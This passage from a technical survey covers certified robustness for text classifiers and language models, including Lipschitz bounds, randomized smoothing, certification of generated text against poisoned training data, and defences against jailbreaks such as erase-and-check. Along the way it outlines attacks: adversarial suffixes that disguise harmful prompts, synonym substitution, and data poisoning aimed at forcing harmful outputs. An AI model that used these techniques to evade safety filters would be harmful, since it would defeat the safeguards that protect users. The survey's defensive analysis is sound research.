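| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |

LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second or less per text. On AG News, where one edit can produce up to 85,686 different texts, exhaustive testing took 29 seconds and IBP took 32, because IBP also had to run the first layers on every edited text. A user who can wait half a minute can therefore get the exact answer for a single edit by exhaustive testing. LipsLev is more useful for two edits, where exhaustive testing ran out of time, but its certified accuracy with two edits was low on every dataset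 except Fake-News, from which Abad Rocamora and colleagues evaluated only 50 articles. They found that longer texts in AG News and SST-2 were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them.

The constraint also makes the classifier much less accurate. On held-out SST-2 sentences, the same kind of network reached 86% to 89% with ordinary training and 63% to 67% with LipsLev. Always predicting the same class gives 55.7%. But none of the ordinary networks' predictions could be certified. The lowest average value of $G$ among them was 129, so certifying a single edit would have required a margin of at least about 129.

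LipsLev does not cover transformers, for three reasons that Abad Rocamora and colleagues list. A tokeniser groups characters into tokens before the model sees them, so the method would also need a constant for the tokeniser. Transformers that read single characters perform poorly on tasks such as IMDB. And attention has no global constant, while the known repairs work for distances between vectors and are hard to extend to edit distance. (Random deletion, which the next section covers, avoids the need for a constant by treating the model as a black box.)

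### Transformers trained with a fixed constant

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept a Lipschitz bound on a transformer throughout training. They removed layer normalisation, changed two other parts of the architecture, and limited the singular values of the weight matrices after every training step.

The first is the residual connection. If a block is 1-Lipschitz, $x + \mathrm{block}(x)$ can still double a distance, and twelve of them can multiply it by 4,096. With $N$ layers, Newhouse and colleagues used

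$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

which is 1-Lipschitz whenever the block is. The second change divides the query-key products by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$. With suitable limits on the weights, this makes attention 1-Lipschitz for tokens of size at most 1. They measure size by the root mean square of a vector's coordinates, and the distance between two texts by the token that changes most.

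A model with two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token with a Lipschitz constant below 2. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. Models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, did much worse.

| Model | Upper bound on the constant | Next-token accuracy |
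|---|---|---|
| Baseline without constraints | none | 39.4% |
| Singular values limited to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Singular values limited to 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| Singular values limited to 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |

The last model also trained on four times as many tokens as the baseline. Its bound is probably extremely loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline, so it operates far from the worst case the bound allows. A loose bound gives a tiny certified radius, however robust the model is.

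Newhouse and colleagues found that a lower constant made small image classifiers more robust to attacks, but they did not report certified radii for text. We can estimate one for the model with a constant of 10, which limits the root mean square change over all next-token scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the difference between two scores could change by up to $\sqrt2 \times \sqrt{50{,}000} \times 10 \approx 3{,}160$ times the change in the input. If the model's first choice leads by 5, the certified radius is about 0.0016. Two word vectors of size 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9, which would be high for synonyms, are 0.45 apart, or about 280 times the radius. For the model that matches the baseline's accuracy, the radius is effectively zero.

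*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares radii with measured distances between words, for a toy classifier that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. A radius of $10^{-4}$ per coordinate was well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling with one letter missing. A radius of $10^{-3}$ reached only the closest synonyms. At that radius, the classifier lost all its certificates once the norm of the matrix that updates its state exceeded 1.

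## Certificates from random changes to the text

Randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box. It therefore doesn't need a finite constant for every layer, as Lipschitz certificates do, or a bound for every operation, as relaxations do. It has the model classify many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common class. The certificate shows that no permitted change to the input can alter that class.

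### Gaussian noise on images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the method its best-known form. Their program adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy. If the winning class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and no other class gets more than $p_B$, no change to the image shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

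can change the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap so much that no classifier can give the two images very different votes.

Gaussian noise has no direct meaning for tokens. Adding it to a token's number in the vocabulary gives an unrelated token or none at all. A program can add it to the word vectors instead, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, word substitutions are neither continuous nor limited in Euclidean length. The noise would also have to be large. If word vectors have length 1 and 300 coordinates, certifying one swap between the two synonyms in the last section, which were 0.45 apart, needs $\sigma \approx 0.35$ at the same vote shares. Noise of that size is typically six times as long as the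 word vector.

### Hiding most of the words

For text, the random change should make copies of the original and of the altered text identical as often as possible. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RanMASK, which hides most of the words. It keeps $k$ of the $n$ words at random and replaces the others with the blank marker that models such as BERT learn to fill in during pretraining.

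Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ words. If a copy keeps none of them, it is the same whether the program started from the original text or the altered one, so its vote is the same too. All $k$ kept words must then come from the $n-d$ unchanged ones, which happens with probability

$$\binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

In the worst case, every other copy voted for the winner and now switches. The winner's share $p$ can therefore fall by at most

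$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and the prediction cannot change while $p - \Delta > 0.5$. With 20 words of which two are kept, there are 190 possible copies.

| Changed words | Copies that show none of them | Largest loss of vote share | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 0.100 | above 0.600 |
| 2 | 153 | 0.195 | above 0.695 |
| 3 | 136 | 0.284 | above 0.784 |
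| 4 | 120 | 0.368 | above 0.868 |
| 5 | 105 | 0.447 | above 0.947 |
| 6 | 91 | 0.521 | impossible |

Six changes would require a share above 1.02, so this bound cannot certify them even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. Keeping more words makes the text easier to classify but shrinks the radius. If the program keeps ten of the 20 words, each word appears in half of the copies, so the bound cannot certify even one change.

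The argument doesn't depend on what the attacker replaces a word with. A synonym, a misspelling and an unrelated word all count as one change, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's synonym list.

### Estimating the vote from a sample

A program can run all 190 copies in the example and find the vote exactly. A film review of 231 words with 23 kept has more than $10^{31}$ copies, so the program has to draw a random sample and allow for sampling error.

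The Clopper–Pearson limit is the usual lower bound on the true share. It exceeds the true share in at most a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of samples. If 950 of 1,000 copies vote for the winner, the limit for $\alpha = 0.05$ is about 0.937. For the 20-word text, this would certify four changes, although the observed share of 0.950 is high enough for five. A small sample restricts the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all 50 copies in a sample agree, the limit is 0.942, which is still too low for five changes.

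The guarantee is therefore weaker than that of the earlier methods, whose bounds hold with certainty if the software is correct. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit may be too high for one text in twenty, but the certificate is false only if the true share is also below the required one. Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001. The certificate also describes the vote over all possible copies, while the prediction a user receives comes from another sample. That sample can give the wrong winner when the vote is close, so their program then returns no answer.

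### How RanMASK loosens the worst case

Zeng and colleagues used a condition that is easier to meet than the one above. The winner can lose a vote on a copy that shows a changed word only if it had that vote before the change. If $\beta$ is the share of such copies whose votes went to the winner before the change, the loss is at most $\beta\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$.

This is correct, but $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimated it for randomly chosen words, found it very close to the overall vote share $p$, and used $p$ in its place, although an attacker would pick the words that matter most.

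Suppose the model classifies 124 of the 190 copies of a 20-word review as positive, including all 37 that show "wonderful" or "moving". The positive share is 0.653, and the estimated loss from two changes is $0.653 \times 0.195 = 0.127$, so RanMASK's condition certifies two changes. But replacing those two words can change all 37 classifications, which leaves only 87 of 190 copies positive, or 45.8%. The radii Zeng and colleagues report are therefore estimates, not proven worst-case bounds.

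With RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, as the classifier, RanMASK's reported median radius on AG News is five words when 90% of the words are masked. Accuracy on unaltered text was 91.1% at that masking rate. At 40% masking, accuracy was 96.2% and the median radius was one word. For a news item of 38 words, five is the largest radius the masking formula allows at 90% masking. Certifying that radius would require a vote share above 0.946 under the worst-case condition, but only 0.902 under RanMASK's.

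On SST-2, the median radius reached two words at 70% masking, but accuracy fell from 92.4% at 30% masking to 83.3%. At 90% masking, accuracy was 49.6%, no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. If "love" is the only positive word in a sentence, masking more than half of the words hides it in most copies, so most votes come from copies without any sentiment.

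Voting also makes attacks harder, for reasons mostly unrelated to masking. Under TextFooler, an attack that searches for harmful synonyms, the AG News system kept 55.1% accuracy when the copies voted but 42.7% when the program averaged their scores. Such attacks rely on small changes in the model's scores, and voting hides many of those changes.

### Random synonyms

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, had earlier certified substitutions from a known list. Their program gives each word $x$ a set $P_x$ of up to 100 related words and builds each copy by replacing every word with a random member of its set. If the attacker swaps $x$ for a synonym $x'$, the program draws from $P_{x'}$ instead. Let $q_x$ be the smallest share of $P_x$ that also belongs to the set of one of its synonyms. When $R$ words may change, the vote share of any class moves by at most

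$$1 - q_{1}q_{2}\cdots q_{R},$$

where the product runs over the $R$ words with the smallest overlap. The gap between the two leading classes must be more than twice this amount.

If two sets of 100 words share 98, their overlap is 0.98. Changing ten words with this overlap can move the vote by 18 points, and changing 35 can move it by more than 50, which makes a certificate impossible. A long review can therefore be certified against changes to every word only if most of its words have an overlap of exactly 1. This happens when chains of synonyms connect a word to fewer than 100 others, because every word in the group then has the whole group as its set. The copies no longer depend on which member of the group the text contains, much as in the experiment where Dong and colleagues merged synonyms into one vector.

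Ye and colleagues tested the method on IMDB, allowing any word to change. With sets of at most 20 words, a convolutional network classified 88.5% of unaltered reviews correctly and had 65.6% certified accuracy. With 100 words the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with 1,000 they were 67.5% and 65.1%. With BERT, certified accuracy was 87.4%. On Amazon reviews, the convolutional network's certified accuracy was only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for the better of two IBP methods.

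The high figure for BERT depends heavily on the synonym lists. When Zhao and colleagues ran SAFER with the longer lists of Jia and colleagues, its certified accuracy on IMDB was 69.2%, which is 18 points lower. They also required 99.9% confidence instead of 99%, but most of the drop probably comes from the lists. The table gives their results for these lists, with no limit on the number of changed words.

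| Method | Yelp, certified | IMDB, certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP with a convolutional network | 83.8% | 68.6% |
| SAFER with BERT | 80.6% | 69.2% |
| CISS with BERT | 90.6% | 76.5% |

SAFER gained almost nothing over interval bounds on IMDB and did worse on Yelp, even though it used a much stronger model.

### Noise behind a shallow encoder

CISS, the method of Zhao and colleagues, combines interval bounds with Gaussian noise. A small convolutional encoder turns the text into a vector $s(x)$. IBP gives a range for each coordinate of this vector over all permitted substitutions, and from these ranges the program computes the largest distance $\hat{R}$ that any substitution can move it. It then adds noise to the vector, and BERT classifies the noisy copies. The Gaussian certificate applies to the encoded vector, so the prediction is safe if

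$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) \geq \hat{R}.$$

BERT appears only through its votes. When Zhao and colleagues tried to carry the intervals through it as well, they could not certify anything.

Training adds a penalty whenever $\hat{R}$ approaches too close to the certified radius or exceeds it. With $\sigma = 1$ and 30,000 copies, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 3.5, so the encoder has to place all permitted versions of a text within that distance of the original. The choice of $\sigma$ has little effect because the encoder can rescale its output to suit the noise. Certified accuracy on Yelp stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as $\sigma$ went from 0.5 to 4.

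Zhao and colleagues present the noise as a causal intervention that removes the influence of writing style on the prediction. The certificate depends only on the interval bound and the vote, not on this interpretation.

### Random deletion and edit distance

Masking cannot handle an inserted word, because every copy of the longer text has one more position than any copy of the original. *RS-Del* instead deletes each element of the input independently with probability $p$. If an attacker inserts a word and the program deletes it, the result is a copy that the original text could also have produced. The method was developed for detecting malicious software, with two classes. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to several classes and applied it to text.

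Let $g$ be the gap between the vote shares of the two leading classes. If the attacker replaces $r$ words, the copies that have lost all of them are the same as before. Their probability is $p^r$, so each class's share moves by at most $1-p^r$. The leader could lose that much while the runner-up gains as much, so the prediction is safe if $g > 2(1-p^r)$. The conditions for the three kinds of edit are

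$$\begin{aligned}
\text{replacing } r \text{ words:} &\quad p^r > 1 - g/2,\\
\text{inserting } r \text{ words:} &\quad p^r > 1/(1+g),\\
\text{removing } r \text{ words:} &\quad p^r > 1-g .
\end{aligned}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $g = 0.8$, the certificate covers four replacements, five insertions or 15 removals. Removing a word does little harm because most copies already lacked it. Replacements are the worst case, so their condition also gives the radius for any mixture of edits.

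Even with a unanimous vote, $p^r$ must be above one half, which limits the radius $r$ to three edits at a deletion rate $p$ of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%. The table lists these limits alongside results from Huang, Marchant and colleagues, who fine-tuned RoBERTa on randomly shortened texts. LUN and SatNews are collections of unreliable and satirical news.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Deletion rate | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
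|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 80% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 90% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 90% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 90% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 95% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

On the spam and LUN data, the median is already at the limit set by the deletion rate, so a more robust classifier could not raise it without a higher rate. On IMDB, the votes keep the median below the limit.

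A radius of two edits covers more than a radius of two replacements, so the numbers for deletion and masking are not directly comparable. Huang, Marchant and colleagues therefore also counted the texts that each certificate covers. On AG News, deletion and masking at 80% both had a median radius of two, but the deletion certificate covered at least two and a half times as many texts. On SatNews, it covered up to $10^{10}$ times as many at equal certified accuracy. Nearly all of these texts are strings of random words, so the count is weak evidence of which certificate covers the changes an attacker would choose.

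They also retrained RanMASK for this comparison. On AG News they found a median radius of two words at 80% masking and four at 90%, compared with three and five in the original paper. A stricter bound may explain the difference, although the training settings differed too.

Text-CRS, which Zhang, Hong and colleagues published in 2024, has separate certificates for substitutions, reorderings, insertions and deletions. For insertions and deletions, it limits both how far words move and how much the word vectors change. According to Huang, Marchant and colleagues, these limits cover only some of the texts within a given edit distance. They could not derive even a one-edit certificate from Text-CRS for any text longer than two words, so they left it out of their comparison. Its certificates can still be useful against the narrower changes it was designed for, but they are not edit-distance radii.

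### Large language models

Smoothing is one of the few certification methods that an outsider can try on a commercial language model, because it needs only the model's answers. SelfDenoise, by Ji and colleagues (2024), has the language model fill in the masked words before it classifies the text. The masking proof still applies because the filled-in words depend only on the visible ones, so filling and classifying together act as a single classifier of masked text.

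In *CluCERT* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Wang, Jin and colleagues looked for larger radii with less computation. A language model first ranks the words by importance, and the program keeps only the most important. The program then builds 1,000 copies in which synonyms replace randomly chosen words, groups the copies by meaning, and discards all but the largest group. ChatGPT-3.5, by then an old model, classifies the remaining copies. Preparing the copies this way was about 6.8 times as fast as with SelfDenoise.

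| Dataset | RanMASK, average radius | SelfDenoise, average radius | CluCERT, average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

There are problems with treating CluCERT's radii as certificates. Like RanMASK, CluCERT replaces a worst-case factor with the observed vote share. Its radius also counts changes to the shortened text, but changing one word in the original can alter the ranking and so change several of the words that remain.

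The masking proof also assumes that a filled-in word depends only on the visible words, but the program fills in synonyms of the hidden word. If the attacker replaces "good" with "poor", the copies that hide this word contain synonyms of "poor". They no longer match the copies of the original text, and the proof depends on that match.

Discarding copies weakens the bound further. If the attacker's changes affect 200 of 1,000 copies and the program keeps 400, the affected copies could make up half of the votes instead of a fifth. Wang and colleagues prove that the radius grows if grouping widens the gap between the classes, but they still use the original limit on how far the vote can move, even after filtering the copies. Their results are better read as measurements of how stable the answers are than as proofs.

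*RobustMask* (2025) extends masking to neural ranking models, which order documents for a search query. It replaces the original model with a smoothed one that combines the original's results over many masked copies of the input.

### What the guarantee costs

The main argument for smoothing is that it avoids the problems described in the previous sections, because it needs no relaxation of attention and its bound doesn't widen with depth. Ye and colleagues stress that their method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with pretrained and subword models. At the time, they believed they were the first to achieve practically useful certified accuracy for a system as large as BERT.

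The certificate covers the vote, not the original model. If a user sends the full text to RoBERTa once, a single changed word may still flip the answer. The guarantee requires running the vote for every prediction, and usually also fine-tuning the model on altered texts.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues used 1,000 copies for each prediction and 4,000 more for each radius. Certification across their datasets took about 250 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Deletion was about three times as fast as masking because it shortens the text. LipsLev is far faster, but it covers only small convolutional models. With a commercial language model, using 1,000 copies could require up to 1,000 paid requests to answer one question.

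The extra computation also makes these systems look more robust in tests than they are. Huang, Marchant and colleagues stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. On SatNews, Clare, an attack that can insert as well as replace words, ran out of time on every attempt against both smoothed systems, so their accuracy was the same as on unaltered text. On AG News, RanMASK kept 77.3% accuracy against Clare and CERT-ED kept 67.9%, but CERT-ED is faster, so the attack made twice as many queries to it.

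Larger radii also require the classifier to work with very little text. At a deletion rate of 99%, a spam message of average length keeps about two words. The system still classified 84.2% of messages correctly, with a median radius of 25 edits, which suggests that scattered words are often enough to recognise spam. On AG News, where a copy often has no words left, accuracy fell to 25%, no better than guessing among the four categories. Smoothing therefore suits tasks where the evidence is spread over a long text, and works poorly when one word such as "not" decides the answer.

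Treating the model as a black box also limits how much smoothing can prove. Ye and colleagues show that their bound is the best possible from the vote shares alone, because some other classifier with the same shares would be only as robust as the bound guarantees. Proving that a model is more robust than that would require using its weights.

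## Which text changes a certificate covers, and what it could mean for generated text

Relaxations, Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing all prove that a prediction holds over a stated set of inputs. Users usually want a model to treat all texts with the same meaning alike, but no formula describes the set of such texts. Researchers approximate it with word lists, regions of vectors or a limit on the number of edits. If the approximation is poor, a valid proof can miss changes that matter, or guarantee a wrong answer for a text whose meaning has changed.

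### What a synonym list lets in and leaves out

*NLP Verification* gives the example of replacing "good" with "best", which can change the right answer in SNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. Suppose the first sentence is "My good friend Anna lives next door" and the second is "My good friend lives next door". The first implies the second, but not if "best" replaces "good" in the second. If the list allows this swap, a model can be certified only if it gives both versions the same answer, so a certified model must get one of them wrong.

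The same list leaves out "My good friend is my neighbour", which means much the same as the original. No list of single-word synonyms produces this sentence, because "is", "my" and "neighbour" are not synonyms of "lives", "next" and "door". The model may fail on it even with a certificate for every permitted swap.

Word lists also ignore context. "Chilly" can replace "cool" in a weather report but not in a film review. Jia and colleagues used a language model to remove substitutes that made the text improbable, which would probably rule out "a chilly film". But such a filter would let "my good friend" become "my best friend", which is just as natural but means something different.

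Which changes are safe also depends on the task. A language model rephrased "How long will I be contagious?" as "How many years will I be contagious?" A filter that detects medical questions should classify both the same way, but a system that answers them should respond to each differently.

### How few sentences a small region contains

*NLP Verification*, by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of vectors and the meanings of sentences. It measures the gap on two filters, one that detects people asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that detects medical questions. As in the text tasks of VNN-COMP, the proofs cover only a small network that classifies sentence vectors, not the language model that produces them.

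They first drew a cube around each sentence's vector, letting every coordinate move by up to 0.005. A verifier proved most of these cubes safe. They then rewrote the sentences by adding typos, repeating or dropping words, and changing word order. They also used a language model to paraphrase the medical questions. Only 2,821 of the 144,500 rewritten robot questions and 10 of the 11,209 rewritten medical questions fell inside any cube.

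The table compares these cubes with larger ones and with boxes drawn around rewrites of each sentence. All the proofs in it come from ERAN, an incomplete verifier.

| Region around each sentence | Robot: rewrites inside | Robot: regions proved | Medical: rewrites inside | Medical: regions proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ±0.005 | 1.95% | 88.7% | 0.09% | 97.9% |
| Cube, ±0.05 | 38.5% | 0.0% | 28.5% | 5.0% |
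| Box around rewrites | 47.7% | 1.8% | 28.7% | 50.1% |

Shaping the boxes to fit actual rewrites helped in a different way for each type of question. For robot questions, the boxes had about the same volume as the larger cubes but contained nine percentage points more of the rewrites. For medical questions, the boxes contained no more rewrites than the larger cubes, but the verifier could verify ten times as many boxes as cubes. This gain must come from the boxes' shape, since they had about 200 times the cubes' volume.

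A complete verifier, Marabou, raised the share of proved boxes to 11.7% for robot questions and 61.6% for medical ones. Adversarial training inside the boxes raised these figures to 45.1% and 82.2%.

These results probably overstate how well the boxes cover rewrites, because the test rewrites came from the same kinds of program as the rewrites used to draw the boxes. The counts also include rewrites in boxes that no verifier proved safe, so the share of rewrites with a proof could be much lower than 47.7%.

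The training also helped on rewritten test sentences. In a later experiment with more varied rewrites, the filter's recall, the share of robot questions it caught, rose from 71.9% to 94.7%. But the filter raised more false alarms, so the share of flagged sentences that were robot questions fell from 94.8% to 81.3%. With vectors from a much larger language model (2.7 billion parameters), the trained filter caught 99.0% of robot questions, but only 58.5% of the sentences it flagged were robot questions.

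A region can also contain sentences that belong to another class. Casadio and colleagues asked a chatbot to rephrase a message in which the writer says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?" It returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity. If a verified box contains the vectors for both sentences, the classifier is guaranteed to wrongly flag the second as a question about identity. Nobody can check for such errors by listing the sentences in a box, because there is no general way to turn a vector back into text.

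### A radius for one word vector

Shi and colleagues, Bonaert and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues report a certified radius for one word's vector rather than a count of the words or sentences covered. Liu and colleagues write that such a certificate removes the concern about synonym attacks within the certified region. This is true of any synonym whose vector lies in that region, but the radius alone doesn't show whether any do.

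Suppose a word's three nearest substitutes lie at distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. A radius of 0.1 covers none of them. The largest improvement Liu and colleagues found, a factor of 3.6, would increase the radius to 0.36, which still covers none. A radius of 0.7 would cover two. But even if every word in the sentence had a radius that large, the certificates would cover only one changed word at a time, because each proof holds only if the other words stay the same.

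Liu and colleagues also list as a threat changes in how a text is split into tokens. These changes usually alter the number of tokens, but a ball around one vector only covers inputs with the same number. Counting the permitted substitutes inside each certified ball would make these results much easier to interpret.

### Stable answers and valid answers

A classifier makes one decision per input, so a single margin describes its worst case. A language model chooses each token of an answer from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens.

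Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish two properties. An answer is stable if no permitted change alters any of its first $L$ tokens. It is valid if no permitted change makes the model produce something from a forbidden set. Their permitted changes are to the training data, where an attacker tampers with a limited number of examples. If the attacker changes the prompt instead, the same two properties become

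$$\begin{aligned}
\text{stability:} &\quad f(\tilde{x})_{1:L} = f(x)_{1:L} \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \in B(x),\\
\text{validity:} &\quad f(\tilde{x}) \notin H \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \in B(x),
\end{aligned}$$

where $f(x)$ is now the generated text and $H$ is the forbidden set.

Stability is often stricter than a user needs. An answer that changes its first word from "You" to "To" is not stable, even if it gives the same advice. A harmful answer can also be stable. Validity allows harmless rewording, but it also allows an empty answer, and someone has to write down the forbidden set. Forbidding "take ten tablets" does not forbid "take 10 pills", so paraphrases are a problem in the output as well as the input.

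In generation, unlike classification, each output token becomes part of the model's input, so changing one token changes the input to every later prediction. Suppose an answer begins "You may take", and a certificate guarantees that the fourth word cannot change as long as the first three stay the same. If an attacker can change "You" to "Never", the certificate no longer applies.

To certify stability, a verifier can work through the answer one token at a time. Once it has proved that the first token cannot change, the model always chooses the second token after that same first token, so a certificate for the second choice that relies on this is valid too. The certified part of the answer ends at the first token the verifier cannot prove stable, even if the model was only choosing between two equally good words.

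Validity is harder to prove in general, because a forbidden phrase could follow any opening. Ghitu and Wicker simplify the problem by assuming the model has already written the first words of a particular harmful answer. They then ask whether the attacker can force the next word. Such a proof doesn't rule out the same phrase after a different opening.

### Certificates against tampered training data

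Ghitu and Wicker obtain certificates by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part, and having the models vote on every token. Each tampered example can then corrupt only one model.

Suppose 20 models give nine votes to one token, eight to a second, two to a harmful token and one to a fourth. An attacker who corrupts one model can change the output by moving a vote from the first token to the second, so the output is not stable against one tampered example. To make the harmful token win, the attacker has to move five votes to it, three from the first token and two from the second, which gives it seven votes against six for each of them. The output is therefore valid against up to four tampered examples.

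One experiment used 20 models trained in this way on human preferences between helpful and harmless answers, and was repeated with three small language models of one to four billion parameters. Against one tampered example, plain voting certified an average of about six tokens as stable, and a more elaborate voting rule certified about eight. Against nine tampered examples, plain voting certified half a token or less. Validity was certified for much longer, for 20 to 25 tokens against one tampered example and eight to nine against nine.

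In another experiment, 500 models voted on which external tool an assistant should call. For the median request, an attacker would have had to tamper with at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to cause a different valid tool call. But the assistant chose the right tool only 67% of the time, and a wrong choice can have a certificate too. Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

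These certificates do not cover altered prompts, which Ghitu and Wicker leave as an open problem. Voting cannot protect against an altered prompt because every model receives the same prompt, so one changed word can affect every vote.

### Checking a prompt with parts erased

Two methods for certifying large language models against altered prompts avoid the difficulties of generated text by certifying an ordinary binary classification of the prompt, such as whether a filter flags it as harmful.

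Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, protects a harmful-prompt filter against added tokens. Suppose an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful prompt to disguise it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these 21 versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check must also reject the disguised prompt.

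This proof needs no relaxation or random sampling, and it works for a filter of any size. The guaranteed detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. The guarantee does not cover paraphrases, because erasing tokens from a paraphrase does not restore the original prompt.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the altered prompt has 60 tokens, an added block of up to 20 tokens requires 21 checks if it must be at the end and 1,011 if it can be anywhere. If the attacker can instead scatter up to three tokens through the prompt, the program needs 36,051 checks.

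Harmless prompts have no such guarantee, and the extra checks can only increase false alarms. For example, erasing the end of "How do I kill a process in Linux?" leaves "How do I kill", which a filter may well flag.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes erase-and-check in its tests on Llama 3, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Erase-and-check reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 84.2% to 12.4%, but accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 88.5% and response time rose from 0.85 to 4.2 seconds. The paper describes the method as a heuristic and gives no certified accuracy for it, although the method has a proof for added tokens.

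### A certificate for replaced tokens, and an error in it

Cheng and colleagues instead propose a certificate against replaced tokens. Like RanMASK, their method takes a vote over copies of the prompt that each show a random share of the user's tokens, but it hides the rest by blocking attention to them. Each vote records whether the model refuses that copy. They also fine-tuned the model on partly hidden prompts so that it could recognise a harmful request from fragments.

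The proof assumes that the attacker cannot change the system's instructions and only replaces tokens in the user's message. It does not cover an appended suffix, although the paper describes an attacker who can also insert and delete tokens. The result also holds only with 99.9% confidence.

Cheng and colleagues report that with 70% of the tokens visible, the attack's success rate fell to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1%. They also report that 73.5% of harmful prompts had a certificate against five replaced tokens. A response took 1.95 seconds. Computing the certificates was much slower, requiring 100,000 copies per prompt and about 450 H100 GPU hours for all the tests.

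However, the certificates do not follow from the proof. Let $\rho$ be the share of copies that show none of the replaced tokens. As with the earlier votes over masked or shortened texts, the leading class must lead by more than $2(1-\rho)$. The proof derives this condition, but the theorem and the program use a threshold of $1-2\rho$, which is smaller by one.

For example, if a prompt has ten tokens and each copy shows seven, any given token is hidden in only 30% of the copies, so the theorem requires a lead above 0.4. If every copy of the original prompt leads to a refusal, the lead is 1, and the theorem certifies the refusal against one replaced token. But if the model answers whenever it sees the new token, 70% of the copies now lead to an answer, so the overall result is no longer a refusal.

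The condition in the proof requires more than half of the copies to hide every replaced token, even when the vote is unanimous. The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii this requirement allows for a prompt of any length. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%.

| Tokens visible | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | Accuracy on MMLU |
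|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

At the recommended setting of 70%, the method therefore certifies nothing. Its low attack success rate may still be real, but it applies only to the attacks that Cheng and colleagues tried and is not a guarantee against others. Settings with a valid certificate leave the model so little text that it does much worse on ordinary questions.

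### The size of the models certified so far

No deterministic relaxation appears to have certified a complete language model of current size. *NLP Verification* surveys earlier work, in which the text models with deterministic certificates have between about ten thousand and a million parameters, and those with randomised smoothing have up to about a billion. Liu and colleagues used transformers with at most six layers and left out the usual division in layer normalisation. Ataei certified only single attention heads of GPT-2 small.

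Erase-and-check gives deterministic certificates for large filters by checking every possible erasure, without analyzing the model's internal computation. To certify that a 100-token answer stays the same, a relaxation would have to prove that each of the 100 token choices holds against about 50,000 alternatives, with bounds that stay useful through every layer.
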